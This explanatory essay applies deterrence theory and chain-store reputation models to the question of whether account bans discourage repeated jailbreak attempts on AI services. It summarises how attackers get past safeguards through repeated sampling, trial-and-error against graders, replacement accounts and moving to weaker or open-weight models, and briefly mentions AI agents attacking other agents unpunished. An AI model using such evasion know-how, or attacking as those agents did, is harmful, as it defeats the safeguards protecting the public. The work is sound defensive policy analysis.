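# Do account bans deter repeated jailbreak attempts on AI services?

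## What an account ban does and what deterrence means

An account ban is a company's decision to shut a user out of its service. Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, ban accounts for fraud and threats of violence, among other reasons. They also ban users who persistently try to get past a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse to help with, say, a chemical weapon or a piece of malware. A ban stops the banned account. It deters if it also discourages further attempts, either by the person who held the account or by others who hear about the ban. Whether bans deter is harder to answer, because attackers rarely know how reliably a provider enforces its rules. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the deterrent effect of AI account bans directly. The evidence has to come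 from the theory of punishment, research on crime, providers' reports on their own bans, and bans on other online services.

### Jailbreak attempts and why they come in series

Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. A jailbreak attempt is any input meant to bypass those safeguards, whether or not it works. Attempts are repeated when one actor makes more than one, on one account or several.

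A request that a model refuses once may succeed later, because models usually generate their answers with some randomness. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined eight attacks on three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and warned that repeated sampling can bring out unsafe behaviour despite an initial refusal. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers in tests got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the ten attempts were independent, a success rate of 7 percent per attempt would be enough to produce that figure.

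Attackers also learn as they go. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the filters on the first question, four got answers to all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. The sixth question alone took them at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automated grader. Real attackers have no such grader, and Anthropic did not deploy the filters used in the challenge, so these times are a poor guide to current models. Real attackers probably follow the same pattern of trial, feedback and revision, though. Anthropic also expects that a non-expert trying to build such a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

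A ban is more likely to interrupt a jailbreak that takes many attempts. Someone who needs fifty hours of trial and error gives the provider many chances to notice and needs a working account throughout, while someone who needs one lucky answer may get it before anyone looks at the account.

### What a ban removes

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) prohibits attempts to circumvent safeguards. When OpenAI revokes access, it may disable the account, ban the same user's other accounts, and take steps to detect and stop new ones. Disabling an account is easy, but the other measures depend on account linkage, the provider's ability to tell that two accounts belong to the same actor. OpenAI also deactivates accounts for repeated violations after warnings, and lets users appeal bans they think were mistaken. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigations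 into patterns of violations, which can lead to measures against the account.

Many people reach a model through another company's product, where a ban can apply to the company or to one of its users. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, explains that an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user of a developer's product, but it tells developers that the block works only if they keep that user from opening a new account.

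A ban takes away a user's account and whatever they had paid for or stored there, and it makes returning to the service more trouble. The user can still try again, and they still have what they learned from earlier attempts.

### Four effects of a ban

Criminologists distinguish between the ways punishment can prevent crime. In *Deterrence*, Nagin separates incapacitation, which prevents crimes by holding the offender in prison, from two effects on behaviour. General deterrence works through the threat of punishment, and specific deterrence works through the experience of it. All three have counterparts in account bans, and displacement should be considered alongside them. Suppose a programmer keeps trying to get a model to write malware, and the provider bans the account.

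*Incapacitation* is the reduction in misuse that occurs because the account no longer works. The programmer cannot log in on Wednesday, so that day's attempt does not happen. This effect does not depend on anyone's beliefs. A ban incapacitates less thoroughly than prison because it blocks a login rather than confining the person, and the effect lasts only until the person finds another login.

*Specific deterrence* means that the banned person tries less afterwards for fear of another ban. For example, the programmer opens a new account, uses it for ordinary work and avoids malware so as not to lose this one too. Nagin and two co-authors, however, concluded that imprisonment leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly raises it, compared with sanctions outside prison. A ban could also backfire if the programmer mainly learns from it that coming back was easy.

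*General deterrence* occurs when a ban discourages people other than the banned user. For example, an acquaintance who was considering a jailbreak hears about the ban and decides against it.

*Displacement* is misuse that moves to another account, provider, model or method, as when the programmer goes to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking frontier models varied by more than a hundredfold, and they warned that people whom one model stops could look for another. An open-weight model running on the programmer's own computer requires no account, and according to the *International AI Safety Report*, such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. Policing does not always displace crime. In the studies of concentrated patrols that Nagin reviews, researchers found no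 material shift to the surrounding streets, and some of those streets improved. But a drug dealer who changes corners leaves customers behind, while changing websites is easy, so the finding offers little reassurance about account bans.

A provider that looks only at its own service could count a ban as a success when the user has moved to another service. If the user makes malware there instead, the people whose computers it infects are no better off.

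### The decision rule

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of the research, describes deterrence as a theory of choice in which people balance the benefits and costs of crime. The economic version goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that first appeared in 1968. Applied to bans, it needs four quantities. Let g be the attacker's gain from trying. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the provider notices. Let e be the enforcement belief, the attacker's estimate of the chance that detected misuse leads to a ban. And let L be the loss from a ban, including the cost of getting access again. The attacker tries when

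g > d × e × L

The right-hand side is the attacker's expected loss. For repeated attempts, d has to cover all of them together. If the provider has a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of noticing at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.4.

With that value of d, suppose the gain is $30 and, first, that a ban would cost the attacker $200. The expected loss is 0.4 × e × $200, or $80 × e, which exceeds the gain when e is above 30/80 = 0.375. An attacker who thinks the provider bans one in five detected offenders expects to lose $16 and goes ahead. An attacker who thinks it bans three in five expects to lose $48 and is deterred. Both face the same provider and safeguards, and differ only in their estimate of e.

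Now suppose that a ban would cost the attacker $20. The expected loss is then $8 times e, so even an attacker who is certain of a ban after detection (e = 1) expects to lose only $8 and will still try for the $30. Better detection would not deter the attacker either, because with d and e both at 1, the loss is $20, which is still less than the gain.

In general, the belief that tips the decision is g/(d × L), which is below 1 only if L is greater than g/d, here $75. If a ban would cost attackers less than that, their beliefs about enforcement make no difference, so the price of a replacement account matters a great deal. Nagin draws a similar conclusion from a field experiment on unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay because the punishment was unpleasant as well as certain.

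The rule assumes that attackers weigh gains against expected punishment. *Deterred or Detained?*, a paper on the economics of punishment, calls this the rational offender assumption and defends it as empirically well supported, while granting that some doubt it. The rule also assumes that attackers get all of g even if they are banned, but a ban halfway through a long campaign may deprive them of part of it. Finally, the rule treats d as known to keep the focus on enforcement, though attackers have to guess at d just as they guess at e.

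A more serious worry about multiplying d by e is that this makes them interchangeable, since halving either one halves the expected loss. Nagin also describes the certainty of punishment as a product of probabilities (of apprehension, of prosecution given apprehension, and so on), but he points out that equal changes in each need not deter equally. Almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the chance of getting caught, and very little concerns the later stages. One explanation he offers is that arrest itself hurts, through the censure of family and friends and the loss of standing. A flag on an AI account has no such effect, and if the provider does nothing about it, the attacker may never find out. This gives some reason to think that e matters more for bans than its counterpart does in criminal justice, though this is an inference from the difference between the settings and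 nobody has tested it.

### One attacker with many accounts, or many attackers

A provider might ban ten accounts in ten weeks for the same kind of jailbreak attempt, all held by one person. By the fifth ban, this person has little uncertainty about how the provider enforces its rules and knows from experience what they lose in a ban. If the attempts continue, the most likely explanation is that L is too small. Linking accounts can raise L, because a provider that recognises the person can close all their accounts at once. The provider can also respond to the person's whole history instead of treating them as a new customer.

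Alternatively, ten different people may have held the accounts, each deciding whether to try after seeing what happened to the earlier ones. None of them has first-hand experience, so e comes from rumour, forum posts and the provider's announcements. A ban on one person can change the next person's mind, and a provider might ban early offenders partly for that reason, as in the reputation models of game theory.

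*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. People who follow these communities learn about jailbreak techniques as well as bans. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks includes "discoverability", which measures how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, and it gives techniques that are already public the full score on that measure. A single forum post may therefore make readers more afraid of a ban while also making them more hopeful that a jailbreak will work.

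Onlookers can also learn that attacks go unpunished. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents watched other agents attack for days without consequence. The paper argues that such agents would lower their estimate of the risk, which would weaken deterrence unless attacks were sometimes detected and the agents could see it. It proposes this learning as an extension, which its model does not yet include. Because the attackers were software, the case is an analogy for people who follow one another's results, and it has little bearing on a lone attacker with many accounts.

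### What would count as deterrence

Deterrence occurs when people who could still attempt a jailbreak choose not to because they expect a ban. Suppose a provider announced stricter bans without changing its models or filters. If attempts then fell among users it had not banned, fell furthest among those with the most to lose, and did not rise elsewhere, that would be good evidence of general deterrence. Evidence of specific deterrence would require following banned people to their next accounts and comparing them with similar people whom the provider caught but did not ban.

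If an organisation stops the flagged requests after receiving OpenAI's warning email, while it still has access, incapacitation can't explain the change. The organisation may have feared losing access, or an innocent developer may have learned from the email what a customer was doing and stopped it.

Most figures that a provider could easily produce do not establish deterrence. A banned account goes quiet because the ban incapacitates it. If detected attempts fall, attackers may have given up, or they may have changed their methods and so lowered d. If the fall follows the launch of a better filter, people may have stopped because they found trying useless, which is a drop in g rather than an effect of bans. A person who never comes back may have got what they wanted. Ban counts do not establish deterrence either, because they rise with both stricter enforcement and more misuse, and they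 leave out everyone who decided not to try. Nagin makes a similar point about police, that arrests per reported crime cannot measure the risk attached to opportunities that offenders passed up as too dangerous.

Research on prisons had the same problem. Nagin explains that studies from the 1960s and 1970s did not separate deterrence from incapacitation, or the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment. Better studies compare similar people who face different threats of punishment. Nagin singles out a study by Helland and Tabarrok of California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction brought a very long sentence. It compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. The groups were alike in age and time spent in prison, among other things, yet arrest rates were about 20 percent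 lower among those with two strikes, a gap that incapacitation cannot easily explain. A provider that banned users after a fixed number of violations could similarly compare users one violation away from a ban with users two away.

AI safety research has so far modelled the effect of bans but not measured it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that hires testers to attack its safeguards. The testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time they would have lost to their totals. It then compares those totals with experts' estimates of how long would-be attackers are willing to persist. A ban in this model is a delay, in effect L measured in hours, and it dissuades attackers who run out of patience. The model does not include e. Its attackers make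 the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, so none of them holds back for fear of a ban.

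## The chain-store model applied to bans

To ban an account, a provider has to review the case and answer any appeal, and it may lose a paying customer. It might therefore prefer to let any single attacker go, but still have a reason to ban if the ban discourages the next one. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists studied the same choice using a story about a chain of shops and its competitors. They used game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

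### Selten's game

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1974), a working paper published in a journal in 1978, describes a chain with a shop in each of 20 towns. Each town has one local competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to open a rival shop. If a competitor opens one, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war, and everyone sees the result before the next competitor decides. In each town the chain earns 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights. The competitor would rather stay out than face a price war.

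In the AI version of the model, a provider takes the chain's place and 20 attackers take the competitors'. Each attacker either stays away or makes a series of jailbreak attempts. The provider notices every series and either tolerates it or bans the account. Suppose that in any single case the provider does better by tolerating the attempts, even after counting the misuse that a ban would prevent by shutting the account, and that all the attackers know this. If incapacitation alone made a ban worthwhile, the provider would ban every time, regardless of the effect on later attackers, and would not need a reputation for banning.

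Backward induction solves the game by starting from the end. When the twentieth attacker attacks, the provider has no later attackers to deter. A ban would only cost it money, so it tolerates the attack, and the twentieth attacker, who can predict this, goes ahead. Banning the nineteenth attacker would not deter the twentieth, who will attack anyway, so the provider tolerates the nineteenth attack too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth attacker and so on back to the first, so all 20 attack and the provider never bans anyone.

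The provider could announce beforehand that it will ban every attacker. If all 20 attackers believed it, they would stay away and the provider would never have to ban anyone. Game theorists reject this outcome because the threat is not credible. Once somebody has attacked, the provider does better by tolerating the attack than by banning the attacker. A record of past bans does not make the threat credible. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that, by this logic, an entrant who has watched the chain fight every earlier entrant must still expect a peaceful response.

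That conclusion is hard to accept, especially given the payoffs. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, supposes that the chain fights the first seven entrants and that this keeps the next nine out. The chain earns nothing in the first seven towns and 5 in each of the next nine, for a total of 45 with four towns left. Following the induction would have earned it 2 in each of the 20 towns, or 40. The paradox is that a flawless argument leads to a policy that looks worse than the obvious alternative. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten did not expect even well-informed players to follow the argument, and looked for the explanation in the limits of human rationality. Selten also warned against treating the story as a model of a real situation, and this warning applies more strongly when the chain is an AI provider.

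Trockel resolves the chain-store paradox by changing the timing while keeping everyone's preferences known. Suppose the provider decides how to respond before it learns whether an attack has occurred, and attackers cannot see the decision. Someone who has watched seven bans can then reasonably expect an eighth without concluding that the provider is irrational. A confidential written enforcement policy would work somewhat like this. But tolerating every attack is also a consistent outcome in Trockel's version, so the model allows for deterrence but does not predict it.

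### A small doubt about the provider

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found a more influential solution. They kept Selten's sequence of entrants but made the entrants unsure whether fighting costs the incumbent anything. In the version for bans, the provider is one of two types. A firm provider prefers to ban whenever somebody attacks. A lenient provider would rather not ban, but may do so to build a reputation for firmness. The provider knows its own type, while the attackers initially believe it is firm with probability p.

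| What happens | Attacker gets | Lenient provider gets | Firm provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker stays away | 0 | a | a |
| Attacker attacks, provider tolerates it | b | 0 | −1 |
| Attacker attacks, provider bans | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

The number b lies between 0 and 1, so an attack is worth making if the provider tolerates it but not if the provider responds with a ban. The number a is larger than 1, so a lenient provider gains more from deterring one attack than it loses from one ban.

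When only one attacker is left, a lenient provider tolerates the attack, as in Selten's game, and only a firm provider bans. The attacker faces a ban with probability p and expects to gain b − p, so they stay away if p is greater than b.

With two attackers left, a lenient provider bans for certain if p is already greater than b. The ban costs it 1 and leaves attackers' belief at p, which is enough to keep the last attacker away, and that is worth a. If p is below b, a lenient provider can't ban every time, because a ban would then reveal nothing about its type. The last attacker would still hold the belief p and would attack, so the provider would have wasted its money. It can't tolerate every attack either, because a ban would then prove that the provider was firm and deter the last attacker, so a lenient provider would want to ban. It therefore plays a mixed strategy, banning with some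 probability between 0 and 1.

Kreps and Wilson derive this probability from how attackers learn. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the belief after a ban is p divided by the overall chance of a ban from either type of provider. A lenient provider bans just often enough to raise this belief to b, where the last attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away. The overall chance of a ban is then p/b. The next-to-last attacker stays away if p/b is greater than b, that is, if p is greater than b².

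Each further attacker adds another factor of b. With n attackers left, including the one now deciding, that attacker stays away when

p > bⁿ

If p is at least bⁿ⁻¹, a lenient provider bans for certain. If p is lower, it bans with probability

p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹)

and a ban raises the belief to bⁿ⁻¹. This leaves the next attacker indifferent, and in equilibrium that attacker stays away with probability 1/a. A lenient provider that bans thus pays 1 for a 1/a chance of gaining a, which is worth exactly 1. It breaks even, and this is why it is willing to leave the matter to chance.

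A provider loses its reputation for strictness once it tolerates a single attack. Only a lenient provider ever tolerates one, so attackers now put zero probability on the provider being strict. Selten's backward induction then applies, and every remaining attacker attacks. Kreps and Wilson assume that attackers keep believing the provider is lenient even if it later starts banning.

Kreps and Wilson show that, apart from borderline cases, this is the only course play can take if attackers' beliefs are plausible, meaning that a ban never makes the provider look more lenient than toleration would. Without this condition, there are other equilibria in which attackers take a ban as a sign of leniency, so even a firm provider tolerates attacks.

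### One hundred attackers

Suppose b is 0.5, attackers initially believe there is a 5 percent chance that the provider is firm, and 100 of them decide in turn. The fourth power of 0.5 is 0.0625, which is above 0.05, and the fifth is about 0.031, which is below it. An attacker therefore stays away if at least five attackers, including that one, have yet to decide, which is true for the first 96.

The provider would certainly ban any of the first 95 who attacked. If the fiftieth attacked, for example, a lenient provider could ban at a loss of 1 and keep the next 46 away, or avoid that loss and face attacks from all 50 who remained. If the ninety-sixth attacked, a lenient provider would ban with a probability of only about 0.79. Adding the chance that the provider is firm brings the overall probability to 0.8, still well above b.

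The ninety-seventh attacker attacks. A lenient provider then bans with probability 0.05 × 0.875 / (0.95 × 0.125), or about 0.37, and the overall chance of a ban is 0.4, which is below b. If the provider tolerates the attack, the last three attackers all attack too. If it bans, the belief rises to 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, and the ninety-eighth attacker is indifferent. If the ninety-eighth attacks, a lenient provider bans with probability of about 0.43, and a ban raises the belief to 0.25. If the ninety-eighth stays away, the belief stays at 0.125, and the ninety-ninth attacks because that is too low to deter anyone with only two attackers left.

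In these calculations, p is an attacker's belief that the provider is firm, while e in the attackers' decision rule is the belief that the provider will enforce a ban. The fiftieth attacker thinks the provider is very unlikely to be firm (p = 0.05) but is sure of a ban (e = 1), because even a lenient provider would ban when so many attackers are still to come. A provider can therefore deter people who are nearly certain that it dislikes banning.

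How sure attackers are, measured by p, matters little. If p were one in a thousand instead of one in twenty, the first 91 attackers would still stay away. The size of b matters more. At b = 0.1 only the last attacker goes ahead, while at b = 0.9 the last 28 do. The length of the series hardly affects how many attackers go ahead. With 10,000 attackers and the original figures, the first 9,996 stay away.

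The provider must also care enough about the future. Kreps and Wilson consider an incumbent that discounts each later stage by a constant factor. If this factor is below 1/(a + 1), which is one third when a is 2, the provider loses more from the first ban than it would gain from deterring an endless series of later attackers. A lenient provider then tolerates the first attack, and attackers stay away only if p exceeds b. A start-up that expects to run out of money within months might be in this position, though most providers probably are not.

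In this example the provider deters 96 people without banning anyone. Milgrom and Roberts similarly conclude that a firm that can credibly threaten a price war will rarely have to start one. Real AI providers ban accounts routinely. Either many of their attackers are people no ban would deter, or the model's conditions do not hold.

### When the provider misses some attacks

The model so far assumes that the provider notices every attack. To drop this assumption, it helps to return to the quantities in the decision rule. An attacker gets g if tolerated and g − L if banned, where L is the loss from a ban. Dividing both by L gives g/L and g/L − 1, so b is g/L, the gain from an attack as a share of the loss from a ban.

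Under the decision rule, an attacker stays away only if e is greater than b/d. Since e cannot exceed 1, reputation cannot deter an attacker when d is less than b.

The detection probability d also matters above that point. Kreps and Wilson do not include imperfect detection, but their derivation still holds with b/d in place of b, as long as onlookers can tell a missed attack from a tolerated one. When n attackers remain, the next one stays away if p > (b/d)ⁿ. For b = 0.5, p = 0.05 and 100 attackers, this gives the following results.

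| Detection probability d | b/d | Attackers who stay away before the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 84 |
| 0.55 | 0.91 | 69 |
| 0.51 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.5 or less | 1 or more | 0 |

Deterrence changes little as detection worsens, then disappears over a narrow range. A provider whose detection had fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 might see little change in attacks and conclude that it could safely fall further, when another drop of 0.1 would eliminate deterrence.

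### Milgrom and Roberts's version

Milgrom and Roberts reached the same result from different assumptions in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*. In their model, the incumbent always loses by fighting, and the entrants know it. But the entrants are not certain that the incumbent chooses whether to fight. They think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting every entrant, and another small chance that it follows a fixed rule of never fighting.

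Attackers could easily have this kind of doubt about an AI service. They may suspect that software closes accounts automatically, without anyone weighing the costs. Milgrom and Roberts suggest several other grounds for doubt that also apply here. The provider may have committed itself in advance, or bans may serve another purpose in a larger game, such as satisfying a regulator. Companies also consist of many people with different aims, so their decisions may not look like those of a single rational player.

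The second difference is that Milgrom and Roberts's model does not need a mixed strategy, which is perhaps the least believable part of Kreps and Wilson's account, since companies do not normally ban people at random. Incumbents differ in how much a fight costs them, and each knows its own cost while the entrants do not. At each stage, an incumbent fights if its cost is below a cutoff. The cutoff is higher when more entrants remain, so more incumbents fight. Applied to bans, this means that each provider makes a definite decision, which looks uncertain only to attackers who cannot see its costs. When a provider bans someone, attackers learn that its cost is below the current cutoff. Its reputation is the lowest cutoff it has met so far, and it loses that reputation if it tolerates one attack, as in Kreps and Wilson's model.

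Milgrom and Roberts's entrants also differ from one another, and some may want to enter so badly that they would do so even if they were certain to face a fight. Bans can then continue throughout the series while most people stay away, which looks more like a real AI service than 96 attackers holding back from a provider that never has to act. The model also implies an early test, because before the first ban attackers think the provider might never ban anyone, which encourages somebody to try. A ban at that point rules out this possibility and immediately raises the provider's reputation.

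Milgrom and Roberts calculate how many entrants could ever enter against an incumbent that always fights, assuming none is quite that keen. Suppose b, in Kreps and Wilson's notation, is at most 0.25 for every attacker. If attackers initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the service always bans, no more than four will attack, however long the series. At one in a million the limit is nine, and at one in a billion it is 14. If b is at most 0.5 and the initial chance is 5 percent, the limit is four, the same as the number of attackers left after the first 96 in the earlier example.

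Even if everyone knows that the provider is lenient, that may not be enough to restore Selten's result. The induction requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which two entrants both know that the incumbent dislikes fighting, but the incumbent is unsure whether the second entrant knows. Fighting the first entrant would lower the incumbent's payoff by 0.2 and has an even chance of keeping the second out, which would raise its payoff by 1. Its expected gain is 0.3, so it would fight, and the first entrant stays away. Similarly, a leaked document showing that a provider hates to ban customers might not end deterrence immediately if the provider could not tell how many attackers had read it.

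These results should be treated with caution because they depend heavily on which suspicion the modeller assumes. A suspicion of one in a thousand can change the prediction from everyone attacking to almost everyone holding back. Kreps and Wilson concede that they suspect a well-chosen doubt could produce almost any outcome, and that nothing in game theory helps with choosing it. Finding out what attackers actually suspect about AI providers would take surveys and experiments.

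### What the model assumes

Wilson returned to such models five years later in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition* (1987), a paper for a workshop on preventing nuclear war. Wilson doubted that positive results about markets carry over to military and political settings, and thought the models more useful for identifying conditions under which deterrence fails even among perfectly rational players. On that view, the safest lesson for AI services is that reputation cannot deter when d is below b. The positive result, that a slight doubt is enough to keep nearly everyone away, depends on four assumptions: later attackers see every ban, each attacker plays once, a ban hurts the attacker, and the game has a known end.

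In the chain-store game, everyone learns of each fight immediately. A ban on an AI account happens between the provider and one user, and other people hear of it only if one of the two tells them. If nobody else ever hears what happened, a lenient provider gains nothing from a ban and so never imposes one. Each of the 100 attackers in the example then faces the same choice as the last one. The chance of a ban is 5 percent, which is below the b of 0.5, so all of them attack. Attackers in the model also see every tolerated attack, whereas on an AI service these are mostly hidden too. That may help a lenient provider, because attackers can't infer that it is lenient from attacks they never heard about.

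Kreps and Wilson find that relaxing the second assumption, so that one person plays all 100 rounds instead of 100 people playing one each, leaves the equilibrium unchanged as long as the provider knows what the attacker stands to gain and lose. The equilibrium changes when the provider thinks the attacker may not mind bans. An attacker who does mind them then has a reason to attack repeatedly anyway, to pass for one who doesn't. Each side puts up with losses in the hope that the other will give in first.

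Kreps and Wilson derive a formula for which side starts with the advantage when the rounds follow one another very quickly. With p at 0.05, b at 0.5 and a at 2, the attacker has the advantage if the provider puts the chance of facing an undeterrable opponent above about 22 percent. The attacker then begins by attacking, and a lenient provider may give up immediately. An attacker who plays only once has little reason to pretend to be undeterrable, because later attackers would get the benefit. The bluff also depends on the provider linking accounts. If the provider cannot tell that the tenth account belongs to the same person as the first nine, it cannot take that person's persistence into account.

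The model assumes that a ban hurts, meaning that b is less than 1, or equivalently that g is less than L. Someone who can replace a lost account in minutes, and who values the attack more than those minutes, has a b above 1 and will attack whatever the provider's reputation. An attacker whose b is just below 1 is not much easier to deter. If a ban costs $60 and the attack is worth $30, b is 0.5 and four attackers in 100 go undeterred at the start. If the ban costs only about $33, b is 0.9 and the number rises to 28, even with perfect detection.

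Finally, the players in the model know which attacker is last. This knowledge starts Selten's induction, and it is also why the last few attackers go ahead in Kreps and Wilson's version. AI providers retire models, sometimes on announced dates, but a provider that bans accounts across all its models carries its reputation over to the next one. Rasmussen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of uncertain ending. If the game is sure to stop before some fixed date, it behaves like a game with a known end, because the time remaining shrinks towards nothing. If it has the same small chance of stopping after every round, the expected future is always equally long, and there is no last round from which to reason backwards. A provider that might be bought or closed in any given year, with no set date, is closer to the second kind.

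If there is no last attacker, a provider can deter people even if they are all certain that it is lenient. Each ban protects its record, and the record keeps later attackers away. Milgrom and Roberts show that this is an equilibrium when the incumbent values the future enough. They also show that the same game has infinitely many other equilibria, including one in which the incumbent never fights and entrants always enter. Two providers with identical costs, detection and customers could therefore end up with opposite reputations, and the theory doesn't predict which one attackers would fear.

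## Reputation when bans are hard to see and attackers learn

Attackers on an AI service see far less than the chain-store model assumes. Economists have studied what happens to a reputation when opponents have only partial evidence or learn from other sources, and their results range from almost full deterrence to none. Their models are about shops, regulators and car mechanics, so they can only suggest how an AI provider's reputation might form or fail.

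### What ten unpunished attempts teach

Suppose an attacker has no idea how likely a ban is, and thinks every chance between 0 and 100 percent equally plausible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The attacker's estimate before the first attempt is the average, 50 percent. After n attempts, k of which led to bans, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten attempts without a ban lower the estimate to 1/12, or about 8 percent. If the eleventh attempt leads to a ban, the estimate rises to 2/13, or about 15 percent. This attacker has just lost an account but is still much less worried about bans than someone who has never tried.

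This is an estimate of d × e, the chance that the provider notices an attempt and then bans the account. After ten attempts without a ban, the attacker cannot tell whether the provider missed them or tolerated them. A firm provider that notices one attempt in five has a 0.8¹⁰ chance, about 11 percent, of missing ten in a row, and it will look lenient when it does. But a single unpunished attack no longer proves that a provider is lenient, whereas it did in the chain-store model.

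Lax enforcement at the start can take many bans to undo. Suppose an attack is worth $30 and a ban costs the attacker $50, so the attacker goes ahead if they estimate the chance of a ban at below 60 percent. An attacker who starts with an estimate of 50 percent will try. If the provider bans them immediately, their estimate rises to about 67 percent and they stop. If the provider lets ten attempts pass before it starts banning, it needs 16 bans in a row to raise the estimate above 60 percent. After 100 unpunished attempts, it needs 151.

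Few people would sit through 16 bans, but forum users can pool their experience. But their posts are a biased sample. If one attempt in ten leads to a ban, and people post about every ban but only a quarter of their uneventful attempts, about 31 percent of the posts will report bans. Readers who treat that share as the true rate will overestimate the risk of a ban. Boasts about successful jailbreaks have the opposite effect.

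A provider can also try to persuade attackers that its past enforcement no longer matters. If it launches a model with a new enforcement team and attackers return to the uniform prior, one ban achieves what would otherwise have taken 16 bans.

Attackers who are unsure how likely a ban is have a reason to test the provider. Suppose an attack is worth $45, a ban costs $100, and the attacker has time for two attempts. If the attacker initially estimates the chance of a ban at 50 percent, the first attempt loses $5 on average. But half the time no ban follows, and the attacker lowers the estimate to a third, which makes a second attempt worth about $11.67. A 50 percent chance of that gain is worth about $5.83, more than the $5 loss, so the attacker tries. An attacker who knew the chance was 50 percent would stay away, because a second attempt would also lose $5 on average.

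### Reputation on a noisy record

Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, studied a long-lived player whose opponents see only imperfect evidence of what it does. They found that if the evidence is good enough to identify the player's strategy statistically, and the player is patient enough, the player does almost as well as if it could publicly commit to any strategy it chose. For a provider, this would mean deterring attackers nearly as well as it could with an unbreakable promise to ban.

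The result holds because a lenient provider can act like a firm one. If it does, attackers who expect leniency keep hearing of more bans than they predicted. Each surprise makes them think the provider is more likely to be firm, so they can be surprised only a limited number of times before they start to expect bans. A patient provider is willing to keep banning until then.

To build a reputation for banning attackers, a provider needs a record that looks different when it bans than when it tolerates attacks. It also needs enough time. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that players' actions can end a game before the long-lived player has built a reputation. An AI provider could face this problem if one serious case of misuse forced it to withdraw its model.

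Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) conclude in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a reputation formed on a noisy record does not last. In their model, a player is either committed to a fixed action or pursuing its own interests, and opponents do not know which. If a self-interested player would not choose the committed action in a single round, opponents eventually learn which kind of player they face. A lenient provider's reputation for firmness would therefore eventually disappear.

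The reason is that a provider with a good reputation loses little of it by skipping one ban. Suppose that after an attack, reports of a ban appear 80 percent of the time if the provider banned the attacker and 20 percent of the time, through false rumours, if it did not. Attackers expect a firm provider to ban and a lenient one to tolerate the attack. If they are 50 percent sure that the provider is firm and no report appears, their confidence drops to 20 percent. If they start at 99 percent, it drops only to 96. A lenient provider with an excellent reputation will therefore be tempted to skip bans repeatedly, and over time attackers will infer from the lack of reports that it is lenient. In the chain-store model, by contrast, a single lapse ends the reputation.

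These two results are compatible because they concern different times. Fudenberg and Levine take attackers' initial belief as given and ask how well a sufficiently patient provider does from the start, while Cripps and colleagues fix the provider's patience and ask what happens in the long run. As attackers lose faith in the provider's firmness, the provider needs more patience for rebuilding its reputation to be worthwhile, and eventually it doesn't have enough.

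Cripps and colleagues assume that informative evidence keeps arriving whatever the opponents do. In the chain-store game, if all attackers stay away, they learn nothing, and a reputation can survive untested. AI services probably fit the assumption better than the chain-store game does, because some people attack whatever the risk, which keeps producing evidence for everyone else.

Attackers can remain unsure about a provider if the provider may change. In lecture notes on *Reputation in Markets* (2024), Wolitzky describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm occasionally turns from competent to inept or back without its customers knowing. If effort is not too burdensome, there is an equilibrium in which the competent firm always works hard, because customers never become so sure the firm is competent that they ignore a bad result. A new owner or head of enforcement could change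 an AI provider in a similar way. Attackers would then have good reason to take recent bans into account, and the provider would have good reason to keep imposing them.

Attackers may also misunderstand the evidence. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose goods turn out well 80 percent of the time when it makes an effort and 30 percent when it doesn't. If the firm is patient, it can earn at most 1.6 per period when customers know it is self-interested, but close to 2 when they think it might be committed to quality. If customers wrongly believe that a committed firm's goods would turn out well 80.1 percent of the time, the maximum falls back to 1.6, because however hard the firm works, a long record will always look slightly more like that of a self-interested firm making an effort than that of a committed firm.

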